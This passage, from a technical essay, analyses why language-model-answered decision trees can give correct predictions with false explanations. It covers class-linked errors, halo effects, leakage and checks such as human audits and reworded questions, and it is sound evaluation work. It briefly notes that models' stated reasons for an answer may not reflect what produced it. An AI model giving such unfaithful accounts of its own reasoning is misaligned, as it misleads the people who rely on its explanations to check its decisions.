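|---|---|---|---|
| Not broken, wrong size | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | Returned | Yes |
| Not broken, size not wrong | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | Kept | No |
| Broken, no replacement mentioned | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | Returned | No |
| Broken, replacement mentioned | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | Kept | No |

The program correctly predicts "returned" for this review 90% of the time. In one in ten of those cases (9% of the time overall), the explanation falsely states that the product is broken, which the review never mentions. The false path looks more convincing than the true one because 94% of the training reviews at its leaf were for returned products, compared with 87% at the leaf where this review belongs.

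A correct prediction doesn't show that the reason given for it is correct, because several leaves can predict the same class. A wrong answer from the language model can send an input to a different leaf that has the right label, and an accuracy test counts that as a success. This can't happen in a tree with only one leaf per class.

The risk also depends on the review:

| What the review says | Right class, true path | Right class, false path |
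|---|---|---|
| Broken, no replacement, size fine | 81% | 1% |
| Broken, replacement sent, size fine | 81% | 9% |
| Not broken, wrong size, no replacement | 81% | 9% |
| Not broken, size fine, no replacement | 81% | 1% |

In the two middle rows, a wrong answer to Q1 usually leads to a different leaf that still has the right class. In the other two rows, it usually leads to the wrong class, so an accuracy test would detect the error. Therefore, the reviews with the most accurate predictions here also have the most false explanations.

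Gao and colleagues measured errors along real paths using BANKING77, a set of customers' questions to a bank with 77 possible topics. They derived the expected answer to each node question from the topic label. Their first tree asked an average of 7.69 questions per customer question, and 6.21% of the answers on its paths were wrong by this standard. (When reviewers checked 122 disagreements between the model's answer and the expected one in the training data, they judged the model at fault in 83.) The tree misclassified 553 of 3,079 test questions. At least one answer on the path was wrong in 542 of these cases, so the other 11 errors must have come from the tree itself.

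If errors at that rate were independent, about 39% of the paths would contain a wrong answer, but only 18% of the decisions were wrong. Either the errors clustered in the decisions that failed, or many correct decisions also had a wrong answer on their path. Both are plausible. The tree had 309 nodes for 77 topics, so some topics probably had more than one leaf, and a path with a wrong answer could still end at the right topic.

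Errors near the root affect the most explanations. Every review gets the root question, so a 10% error rate there sends about 100 of the shop's 1,000 training reviews to the wrong side. The same rate misplaces about 40 reviews at Q2 and 60 at Q3. Once a review is misplaced at the root, the later questions may not apply to it. For example, the program asks whether the seller replaced a product that was never broken, and even a correct answer can't return the review to the right branch. During training, misplaced reviews also influence which questions the algorithm picks further down the tree.

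A wrong answer at the last question leaves the rest of the path true, but in the shop's tree it always changes the prediction, while a wrong answer at the root often doesn't. For the review about the small size, someone who cares only about accuracy might therefore worry more about Q3 than about Q1, but anyone who has to give the customer a reason should worry about both.

### When errors come in clusters

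Real errors are rarely independent. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people had difficulty with the same texts. In the seven tasks with better human agreement, the models matched one researcher's answer on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where the other two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the second group, on average about as much as if two of the 13 models had dissented on each text. On the texts where all three researchers agreed, the disagreement was closer to one model dissenting on every second text.

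Suppose 80% of the shop's reviews are easy, with 2.5% wrong answers, and 20% are hard, with 40% wrong answers. The overall error rate is still 10%. For reviews with the same correct answers as the one about the small size, the program still predicts "returned" 90% of the time, and the share of entirely true paths rises slightly, from 81% to 83%. But the false explanations pile up in the hard reviews:

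| Reviews | Predicts "returned" | Share of those predictions with a false path |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Hard | 60% | 40% |

Explanations are much more reliable than average for customers whose reviews are clearly written, and much less reliable for those whose reviews are confusing. Disputed cases are likely to include many of the confusing reviews.

Clustered errors also limit how much a majority vote can help. If three models made independent errors on 10% of the answers, their majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. With the easy and hard reviews above, it would be wrong 7.2% of the time, even if the models erred independently within each group. If they also tended to make the same mistakes, the vote would help even less. When Goodall and colleagues asked a model the same questions ten times and took the most common answer, the F1 score typically rose by only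 one or two points out of 100.

The same applies to near-duplicate questions on one path. An answerer that takes "the box arrived crushed" as damage to the product will probably say yes to both "Is the product broken?" and "Is the product faulty?", so the second answer won't correct the first, as it sometimes could if their errors were independent. The path then seems to contain two separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same misreading.

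Consistent errors harm the explanation more than the prediction. If the language model makes the same mistakes on new reviews as it did during training, the leaf counts already include their effect. The share of returns at a leaf can then still be a good estimate for new reviews, even when many of the reviews there don't fit the description on the path.

### Probabilities instead of yes and no

ACT turns each response into a yes or no and follows one branch, which is called hard routing. This discards information about how close the decision was. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a listing for a product that supposedly makes people taller was not banned because the model answered yes to the exemption question. The listing didn't mention minors, and the model's probability for yes was only 0.51.

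With probabilistic routing, the program follows every branch and weights it by the probability of the answer. Suppose a review reads, "Two sizes too small, and one seam is already coming loose." Whether this counts as broken is debatable. The answerer gives a yes a probability of 0.45 for Q1, 0.05 for Q2 and 0.95 for Q3. The weight of each leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path:

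| Leaf | Weight | Share of returns in training |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, replacement mentioned | 0.45 × 0.05 = 2% | 25% |
| Broken, no replacement mentioned | 0.45 × 0.95 = 43% | 94% |
| Not broken, wrong size | 0.55 × 0.95 = 52% | 87% |
| Not broken, size not wrong | 0.55 × 0.05 = 3% | 11% |

The weighted average of the last column is 86%, so the program predicts "returned". If the probability for Q1 rose from 0.45 to 0.55, the average would rise to only 87%. With hard routing, the same change would replace the explanation "not broken, wrong size" with "broken, no replacement mentioned".

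The prediction is more stable, but it no longer follows a single path. An accurate explanation would be that the customer probably returned the product because of its size or a defect, with nearly equal weight on each. The program also has to ask every question in the tree, which can mean 15 questions instead of 4 when the tree has four levels of questions.

Probabilities help only if they are lower when the answer is wrong. For the height product, an exemption with a weight of 51% would still have outweighed the ban, but the near tie could have prompted someone to check the listing. A confident mistake would give no such warning. Goodall and colleagues measured certainty by the consistency of ten repeated answers. When more than 90% of the answers agreed, the most common one was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% when half or fewer agreed. For the small Llama 3.2 model, consistency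 did not predict accuracy.

A simpler way to use probabilities is to keep hard routing but change the threshold for a yes. Gao and colleagues raised the accuracy of their BANKING77 tree from 82.0% to 84.8% by choosing the threshold that worked best for the tree as a whole. Oda and colleagues got their best results on three tasks with a threshold of about 0.3, but they warn that if the threshold is too low, the model may say yes where a person would say no. At 0.3, the tree can print "yes" even when the model gave "no" a 69% probability.

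## When the wording does not describe what the model responds to

Some answer errors are *class-linked*, meaning they are more common in one class than the other. These errors can make a question about an irrelevant property look useful.

### A good split from an irrelevant property

Suppose half of the reviews for returned products mention a delivery problem, and so do half of the reviews for kept ones. Correct answers to "Does the review mention a delivery problem?" would then tell the shop nothing about returns. But suppose the answerer responds partly to the tone of the whole review. When a customer is furious about a leaking kettle, it may answer yes although the parcel came on time. When a delighted customer notes in passing that the parcel came two days late, it may answer no. With 1,000 reviews in each class, the answers might be:

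| Reviews | Number | Answered yes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, delivery problem | 500 | 475 (95%) | 25 |
| Returned, no delivery problem | 500 | 175 (35%) | 175 |
| Kept, delivery problem | 500 | 325 (65%) | 175 |
| Kept, no delivery problem | 500 | 25 (5%) | 25 |

The answerer gives a yes for 65% of the returns and 35% of the keeps, so the impurity reduction is 0.3² / (2 × 1 × 1) = 0.045. That is more than the 0.032 for ACT's question about coughing up blood. With correct answers the reduction would be zero, and with 20% random errors its expected value would be close to zero. The shop's owner might read the node as evidence that late parcels cause returns and pay for a better courier, which would not reduce returns.

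Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. The answers are 80% correct overall, and the figure is the same among the returns, the keeps, the yeses and the noes. The pattern appears only when the reviews are split by both class and correct answer, as in the table. Among reviews without a delivery problem, the answerer wrongly answers yes for 35% of the returns but only 5% of the keeps.

Often a property does differ a little between the classes, and class-linked errors exaggerate the difference. Let *p* be the share of a class that has the property, *t* the share of those texts that get a yes, and *f* the share of the other texts that get a yes. With subscripts for the two classes, and plain letters for the average of the two, the gap between the yes-rates is

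gap = (p₁ − p₂)(t − f) + p(t₁ − t₂) + (1 − p)(f₁ − f₂).

Only the first term depends on a difference in the property itself. The other two come from errors linked to the class, and they account for the whole gap in the example above.

Now suppose 30% of the returns and 20% of the keeps mention a delivery problem. The answerer detects 95% of these mentions among the returns and 85% among the keeps, and it wrongly says yes to 20% of the other returns and 5% of the other keeps. About 89% of its answers are correct. It says yes to 42.5% of the returns and 21% of the keeps, a gap of 21.5 points. The first term contributes fewer than 8 of those points. The split reduces impurity by 0.027, four times the 0.007 that correct answers would give.

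### How training ties yes to a class

A question scores well on impurity if its answers separate the classes, even when its wording does not describe what the model responds to. Tree Prompting and ACT can make this mismatch more likely, because both sometimes link "yes" to a particular class while searching for questions.

In the film-review tree of Morris and colleagues, yes corresponds to the positive class and no to the negative class. If a prompt asks whether the review praises the dialogue, a yes for a favorable review that never mentions the dialogue would be wrong, but it would improve the prompt's ranking. The researchers say a generic yes/no verbalizer can help when class names are not meaningful words, such as when the task is to distinguish texts that a language model generated with different settings. They give no separate reason for pairing yes with "positive" in this tree, though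 the ranking needs some rule for comparing answers with labels. Their main safeguard is to use prompts that people can read, and they warn that the prompts and the verbalizer limit how interpretable a tree can be.

ACT's feedback treats yes as the right answer for the positive class. A tuberculosis patient who doesn't cough up blood, and correctly gets a no, is therefore shown as a mistake. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that this link between yes and the positive class is artificial. They kept it because, in practice, the model made better use of feedback about correct and incorrect predictions than of a direct comparison between the two branches.

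ACT hides the task from the answerer and requires clearly worded questions. These safeguards make it harder for the answerer to guess the class, but they don't stop it from responding to other features of the text that correlate with the class.

The tuberculosis trace may contain a small instance of this problem. Its neutral starting question, whether the example belongs to the positive class, names no symptom. Yet the split left an impurity of 0.495, a reduction of 0.005 if the trace comes from the root. With 600 patients, answers unrelated to the disease would produce a reduction that large only 1% or 2% of the time. The answerer may have taken "positive" to mean a positive medical test and said yes more often for people who sounded seriously ill. The starting question is even less neutral for film reviews, since "positive" is also the usual word for a favorable review. Later revisions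 replace this question with more specific ones, which leave less room for interpretation.

### Prompts that work for reasons other than their meaning

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) reported much larger gaps between a prompt's instructions and what a model did. Webson and Pavlick used more than 30 prompt templates for one task, deciding whether one text follows from another. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different one, and some contained an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

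The result closest to a question tree came from T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, which received no examples of the task. Its answers matched the labels for 78% of the pairs of texts, both when the question was whether the first text justified the second and when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the texts were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored only 52.7%.

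Used as a node in a tree, this grammar question would be an extreme case of the problem with the delivery question. The correct answer is always yes, so correct answers would not reduce impurity. But if the model's answers matched the label for 78% of the examples in each of two equal classes, they would reduce impurity by 0.157, more than the shop's Q1. A reader relying on the question's wording would conclude that grammatical sentences tend to follow from one another.

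Webson and Pavlick also trained models on small numbers of examples. The models learned about as fast from irrelevant prompts as from proper instructions, and the answer words mattered more than the rest of the prompt. With a proper instruction and 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant "follows" and "no" meant "doesn't follow" than when the meanings were reversed. Models often did better with an irrelevant question answered "yes" or "no" than with a proper question answered "cat" or "dog". For verbalizers, this suggests that the word "yes" can favor one class whatever the question is.

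Prompts with no text besides the two passages usually did much worse, so the researchers concluded that the models were not simply ignoring their prompts. The wording affected the results, but not in the way a person would expect from reading it.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the apparent text of an optimized prompt can reveal almost nothing about what the prompt does. The researchers studied continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that a program adjusts to improve a model's answers. People had read such prompts by translating each part into the nearest word. The researchers chose 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, such as definitions of other tasks, and searched for prompts that would translate into them. Over five tasks, these prompts generally came within about 2% of the accuracy of unrestricted ones.

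This finding would apply if someone tuned a node's prompt as a list of numbers and then printed the nearest words as its question. It doesn't apply directly to ACT or to Tree Prompting's written instructions, because the answerer reads the exact text printed at the node.

### Leakage through concept scores

Researchers have studied a similar problem in *concept bottleneck models*. The first part of the model scores the input on several named concepts, such as "fur" or "claws", and the second part predicts the class from those scores alone. As with a question tree, a person can inspect and correct the intermediate results.

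Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain *leakage*, in which the scores carry information that their names don't describe. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so having them doesn't distinguish one animal from the other. But the first part of the model might give "fur" a slightly higher score than "tail" for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The second part can then learn to identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

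Leakage can occur even when the first part is trained without the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the correct concept labels were the same for every image and useless for the task. The researchers trained the first part on these concepts before introducing the odd-or-even task. Using the first part's scores, the second part was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores partly reflected the digit's general shape.

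Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even when a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, increased tremors and Parkinson's may not be strongly related in the data. The same conclusion applies to question trees.

Leakage can also make a prediction worse when a person corrects a score, because replacing the score with the true value removes any information hidden in it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses such corrections as a test. Supplying the true concepts raised accuracy for a model that passes on only yes or no for each concept, but sharply lowered it for one that reads continuous scores.

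The delivery question would fail this test. Predicting "returned" after a yes and "kept" after a no is correct for 65% of the 2,000 reviews. If someone corrected all 400 of the model's wrong answers, 350 correct predictions would become wrong and 50 wrong ones would become correct, so accuracy would fall to 50%. When a customer successfully disputes a false answer at such a node, the correction will usually turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

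*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. It also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leaky model can respond well to corrections if it is trained to. The point about partial explanations is fair for the question with yes-rates of 42.5% and 21%, where the property explains part of the gap, but not for the original delivery question, whose wording explains none of the gap. Neither ACT nor Tree Prompting trains the answerer or the tree to handle corrections.

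### How far yes/no answers prevent leakage

Most of the evidence on leakage concerns continuous scores, while a tree such as ACT uses only yes/no answers. Hard answers to narrow factual questions plausibly leave much less room for hidden information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) supports this with artificial data in which the concepts were uninformative by design. A model that used continuous scores was still highly accurate, but with hard answers, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

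Suppose the 95%, 35%, 65% and 5% in the delivery example are now the probabilities that the answerer gives to yes for every review in the four respective groups. A program that reads these probabilities can identify the class of every review: returned above 80%, kept between 50% and 80%, returned between 20% and 50%, and kept below 20%. If the program instead counts anything above 50% as a yes, this rounding removes the leak completely, because every review gets the correct answer and the question gives no impurity reduction.

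But if the program draws each answer at random according to those probabilities, the original yes-rates and the reduction of 0.045 both return. The same happens if the probabilities vary between reviews and cross 50% in the same proportions. Hard answers remove the information in the degree of confidence but keep any information in the pattern of errors.

Some definitions of leakage miss the information carried by wrong answers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that continuous scores add to the hard answers. A tree that receives only hard answers has no leakage by this definition, even though the answers to the delivery question carry information about returns only because some of them are wrong. Havasi and colleagues also describe hard concepts as safe, but the second part of their models learns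 from the true concept labels. ACT lacks that protection because it fits its tree to the language model's answers, including the errors.

Several leaky questions together can also reveal more about the class than one alone. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more information about the images than one might expect. If the shop had three questions like the one about delivery, with errors that were independent within each class, a majority vote over their answers would predict the class correctly 72% of the time, and a vote over five would do so 76% of the time. The extra questions would help less if their errors all came from the same impression of the review.

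The argument for narrow factual questions is stronger, because they tend to get fewer wrong answers and this limits the damage. Suppose a property is equally common in two classes of equal size, and a share *e* of all answers is wrong. Class-linked errors can then create a gap of at most 2*e* between the yes-rates. The largest possible impurity reduction is e / (2(1 − e)), which occurs when no text has the property and every error is a false yes in the same class. For a property that half of each class has, the limit is much lower:

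| Share of wrong answers | Limit if no text has the property | Limit if half of each class has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.0008 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| 20% | 0.125 | 0.095 |

The reply therefore holds when the property is common and the answerer is accurate. If 2% of the answers are wrong, errors alone can't produce a reduction of even 0.001. The reply is much weaker for a rare property. If 6% of the answers are wrong, errors alone could produce a reduction of 0.032, as much as ACT's question about coughing up blood. So 94% accuracy on that question would not be enough to show that coughing up blood separated the patients. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) likewise warns that accurate concepts can still leak.

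### Halo effects in current models

A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression or one impressive detail influences a judgment about something else. In a question tree, it causes class-linked errors if that impression or detail is more common in one class.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tests models on tasks very similar to answering a node question. The researchers put names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and had 19 models annotate them in 39 tasks with two possible answers. The names changed the models' judgments of character, competence and employability. The direction of the change depended on the question, and when asked whether to hire someone, the models favored people with minority names. A tree that asks whether an applicant seems competent could therefore split partly on names,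 even though the question mentions only competence.

Naming a famous backer can raise a language model's assessment of a business. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed a business model. The two famous names raised the assessment by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with the unknown one. Trees that predict startup success, such as those in *GPTree*, could be vulnerable to this, since successful founders may be more likely to have famous backers.

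An effect of this size is much weaker than the one in the delivery example. Suppose a famous name raised the yes-rate from 44% to 56%, and such names appeared in every text in one class and none in the other. With equal classes, the impurity reduction would be only 0.007. Even a rise from 0% to 12% would give only 0.032. Reaching 0.045 would take a stronger cue, or several cues that shifted the answers in the same direction.

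A label attached to the text can also influence the model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored research proposals that were each labeled with a source. The label affected the overall scores, but the actual source had no detectable effect. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't remove the bias.

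Asking one question at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays on several criteria. When a model gave all its scores in one response, the scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Using a separate call for each criterion halved this halo effect. ACT and Tree Prompting already ask their questions separately, which is an advantage over a single prompt with a long checklist. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo effect than trained human graders, so having a person answer the questions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

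A stronger model won't reliably correct a weaker one's mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When one of these classifiers, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More reasoning and more expensive models didn't change the overall pattern. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect faulty human labels or unwritten grading conventions, and the study didn't test whether errors depended on a class. But it shows that two models can agree on an answer without either judging the criterion as people do.

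Better instruction-following has almost certainly reduced the extreme failures of 2021. Kimi K3 identified singular and plural uses of "they" correctly 94.5% of the time, which it could not have done if it had treated the question as being about something else. The halo studies show that smaller influences remain, but they can't show how much the problem has shrunk, because they change details around a fixed question, while Webson and Pavlick changed the question itself. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether language models can annotate text, which it treats as well established, and what their annotations measure, which it treats as an open question even where the models agree with people.

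### Asking the model for its reasons

The shop could ask the answerer to explain each yes, but the stated reason may differ from the actual one. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) examines how a photograph's setting affects the price models give for the same necklace, and also asks the models about their reliance on the setting. It treats the replies only as evidence of what a model will say about its reliance. It cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that stated reasons don't always reflect what produced an answer.

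If a furious review mentions both a leaking kettle and a late parcel, the language model might answer yes to the question about delivery problems and quote the sentence about the parcel. The quotation shows that the answer is correct, but the model could have produced the same quotation even if the angry tone had caused the yes. If the parcel had come on time, the yes would be wrong. Asking for a quotation might then expose the error, or the model might quote "it was leaking when I opened the box" as a delivery problem.

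## How to check a reading before relying on it

The most direct way to check a tree's answers is to have people answer the same questions.

### Have people answer the node question

For each node, the shop draws a random sample of reviews that reached it and asks people to answer the node's question for each one. The reviews should come from that node because a question can be harder there than at the root. They should also be new, because the program chose the question based on the model's answers for the training reviews, where errors that happened to favor the right class may be unusually common. The people shouldn't see the class or the model's answer, since knowing that a customer returned the product could affect how they read a vague complaint.

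Suppose people label 100 reviews and 90 of the model's answers match theirs. This estimates the model's true accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. If the sample has 50 reviews from each class, the margin for each class is about 8 points.

The shop should count errors separately for each combination of class and correct answer, because overall accuracy can hide errors that are more common in one class. In the first delivery example, an audit of 25 reviews from each of the four groups would find about 9 false yeses among the returns without a delivery problem and 1 among the keeps without one. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In the milder example, where 20% of the returns without a delivery problem and 5% of the keeps without one got a false yes, an audit of 50 returns and 50 keeps would find about 7 false yeses among the returns and 2 among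 the keeps. That difference would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the shop would need a few hundred labels to be sure.

An audit can also show whether class-linked errors alone could explain a split. For balanced classes, such errors can reduce impurity by at most e / (2(1 − e)), where *e* is the error rate. If an audit finds ten errors in 100 labels, the true error rate could be as high as 17%, which gives a limit of 0.106. Q1 reduces impurity by 0.12, so reports of breakage almost certainly differ between returns and keeps. ACT's question about coughing up blood reduces impurity by only 0.032, so it would need an audit that finds fewer errors. If an audit found none in 100 labels, the true error rate could still be 3.7%, but the limit would fall to 0.019.

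Random samples work badly when one answer is rare. If 36 of 600 patients got a yes, a random sample of 100 would include about six of those 36. It is better to label all 36 and a sample of the noes, then weight each group by its share of the 600.

People make mistakes too, so a second person should label some of the texts. *HiMu* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions about long videos, is a good example of how to report this. A language model turns each question into a logic tree. Three annotators judged whether 270 of these trees matched their questions, and a fourth repeated 90 of the judgments, giving the same rating for 87 of them (96.7%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.79, because nearly all the trees were correct and the annotators would have agreed on about 84% of them by chance. Chance agreement is also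 high at a node where almost every answer is no, so an audit should report both percent agreement and kappa.

An audit measures how often the answers are wrong, but it can't show what produced the correct ones.

### Reword the question

The next check needs no human labels. The shop rewords Q1, for example as "Does the customer write that the item is broken?", asks the model again, and counts the reviews whose answer changes. It should first ask the original question twice, because some answers may change without any rewording.

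The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose 20 of 200 answers change. If ten go from yes to no and ten from no to yes, the model is probably just inconsistent on borderline reviews. If 18 go from yes to no and two the other way, the new wording makes a yes less likely. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed answers, gives a probability of about 4 in 10,000 for a split at least that uneven if both directions were equally likely.

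Similar average accuracy across different wordings of a question doesn't show that a model gives the same answer to each wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from words like "probably" and "might". Five ways of asking, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?", gave average accuracies between 67.6% and 71.4%. Two wordings that are each right 70% of the time can still disagree on up to 60% of the questions.

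Changing the form of the question can have a larger effect. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, now outdated, on legal texts. Asked to choose between two labels, in the style of "valid or void?", GPT-4o chose the second for 37% of the English texts. Asked only about the first label, in the style of "Is this clause valid?", it said no for 63%. Asked whether it *disagreed* that the first label applied, it said yes for 57%. Braun concludes that models favor the word "no" whatever it means. The English counts fit another description better: all five models rejected the first label more often when a question suggested only that label, in either wording, than when they could choose between two. A node question always suggests one answer, so how often the model says yes depends partly on which answer the question suggests.

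Negating the question, which should reverse every answer, is a hard test to interpret. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that began "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. The likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can also be a request for agreement. These models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and the questions were logic puzzles, so accuracy may be much higher on a plain question about a review.

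Newer models also have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the models had correctly answered the version without "not". The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. They repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it. These were open questions, and the results may differ for yes/no questions. But if a model gives the same answer to a node question and its negation, it may have misread only the negated version.

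It is safer to test with a question about the opposite than to add "not" to the original question. For example, the shop can ask "Does the review say the product works properly?" alongside Q1. If both answers are yes, they usually contradict each other, although both could be correct for a review of a kettle that broke and was then repaired. Two noes are consistent, because a review may not mention the product's condition.

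Some models also lean towards one answer whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and report the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and a coin toss scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%. This measure is useful for rare symptoms. If 6% of patients cough up blood, a model that always says no is right 94% of the time but scores 0%.

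Answers that stay the same when the question is reworded can still be wrong. For example, a language model that treats an angry tone as a sign of late delivery will probably do so however the shop words the question.

### Edit the text

To find out what an answer depends on, the shop can change the text and keep the question. One edit changes only the property in the question, and the answer should follow. Another changes something else, and the answer should stay the same. For the question "Does the review mention a delivery problem?", a set of edits might look like this:

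| Version of the review | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "It leaks everywhere. Useless. I'm furious." | No |
| "It leaks everywhere, so I'm afraid it isn't much use." | No |
| "It leaks everywhere. Useless. I'm furious. It also came a week late." | Yes |
| "It leaks everywhere, so I'm afraid it isn't much use. It also came a week late." | Yes |

An answerer that responds only to tone answers yes to the first and third versions, and one that responds only to delivery answers yes to the third and fourth. Over 50 reviews, the shop would report how often the answer changed when the delivery detail was edited and how often it stayed the same when the tone was edited. If tone explains all the extra false yeses among the returns in the delivery example, rewriting those reviews to be as calm as those for the keeps should reduce their false-yes rate from 35% to about 5%.

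The study of racial stereotypes made edits of this kind, changing only the names in biographies. Hasan and colleagues likewise changed the names and events in their puzzles but not the logic. Replacing "party" with "meeting" or one of three other events changed a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, far less than negation did.

This check comes closest to testing whether the answerer said yes *because* the review says the product is broken, but it covers only the influences that someone thought to edit. A calm rewrite may also be shorter or more formal, and either could affect the answer. A language model can write the edits, but a person should read them to confirm that the correct answer is still the one the test assumes.

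### Keep the tree and replace the answerer

If the printed questions fully determine the classifier's predictions, the predictions should be the same whichever competent model answers the questions. The shop can test this by keeping its tree and having another model answer them.

Wang and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on trees whose nodes hold written rules. In their hardest artificial task, each input is a string such as "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", and a hidden decision tree determines which of four labels is correct. The table shows accuracy in percent.

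| Model that learned the tree | GPT-3.5 answering | Gemini answering | GPT-4 answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 87.5 |
| Gemini | 75.5 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.5 | 57.7 | 99.5 |

GPT-4's tree was almost perfect when GPT-4 applied it and wrong for over 40% of inputs when Gemini did. The two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 41.8% of the inputs, although they used the same text. The rules contained no vague words, so the models evidently differed in how they followed them.

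On descriptions of two similar birds, the waterthrushes, GPT-4's tree scored 62.8% when GPT-4 answered its questions, 66.7% with GPT-3.5 and 68.3% with Gemini. Switching models did not lower the score, but guessing would score about 50%, so the rules did little to separate the birds with any of the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trees are generally interpretable to different models. The artificial task supports a narrower conclusion, that the tree's text alone did not determine how it classified examples.

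All three models are obsolete, and current ones follow written rules far better. But accuracy also fell sharply with a different answerer in the 2026 experiment on the ShARC benchmark, so the problem remains.

The test is more useful when it compares the models' answers at each node, not just the final predictions. A node where two models often disagree probably has a vague question or a weak answerer, and people can label those disagreements first. They can't use these labels to estimate the overall error rate, because the sample leaves out every review on which the models agree. Agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right, since language models share many of their mistakes.

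### Let people apply the rules

People can also answer every question in the tree in place of the language model. Wang and colleagues gave the learned rules to raters with no background in machine learning and asked them to identify creatures from a video game. For comparison, raters also used ProtoTree, an image classifier whose nodes hold small image patches instead of rules. The table shows average accuracy in percent over seven tasks.

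| Tree | Model's accuracy | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Image patches | 84.3 | 72.7 |

GPT-4V wrote the rules and Gemini applied them. The raters scored within about five points of Gemini when they used the written rules, but almost 12 points below ProtoTree when they used its patches. With the written rules, they were right every time on four of the seven tasks, but they scored 70% on one group of fire creatures, where Gemini scored 90%, and 75% on the water creatures, where Gemini scored 97.5%.

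This is good evidence that people can use the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules describe what the model does. The researchers compared the raters' answers with the true species, not with the model's answer for each picture. With accuracies of 90.4% and 95.7%, the raters and the model could have agreed on anywhere from 86% to 95% of the pictures. The model's mistakes are the most revealing cases, because if the model applies the rules as people do, the raters should often make the same mistakes. A score based on the true species counts those shared mistakes against the raters.

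Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar reasoning. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares people, GPT-4 and a statistical model, all learning to classify objects. On the simpler rules, GPT-4 was as accurate as people, but it reported longer rules than the statistical model did, although both sets of rules fitted the data equally well.

A better trial would have people follow the tree, write down their own yes or no at each node, and compare it with the model's answer. Another option is to have them predict the model's answer for a new text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes this approach with a model's own explanations. Its 28 volunteers were students interested in AI research, and 18 used language models frequently, so its results may not apply to customers or patients.

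A language model is a cheaper test reader than a person, but it can bypass the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). When asked to predict how a classifier will label a film review, the model can judge the review itself and often be right. People could do the same. A trial therefore needs a second group that makes the predictions without seeing the tree, so that the difference in accuracy between the groups measures what the tree adds.

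### Rewrite or drop a question that fails

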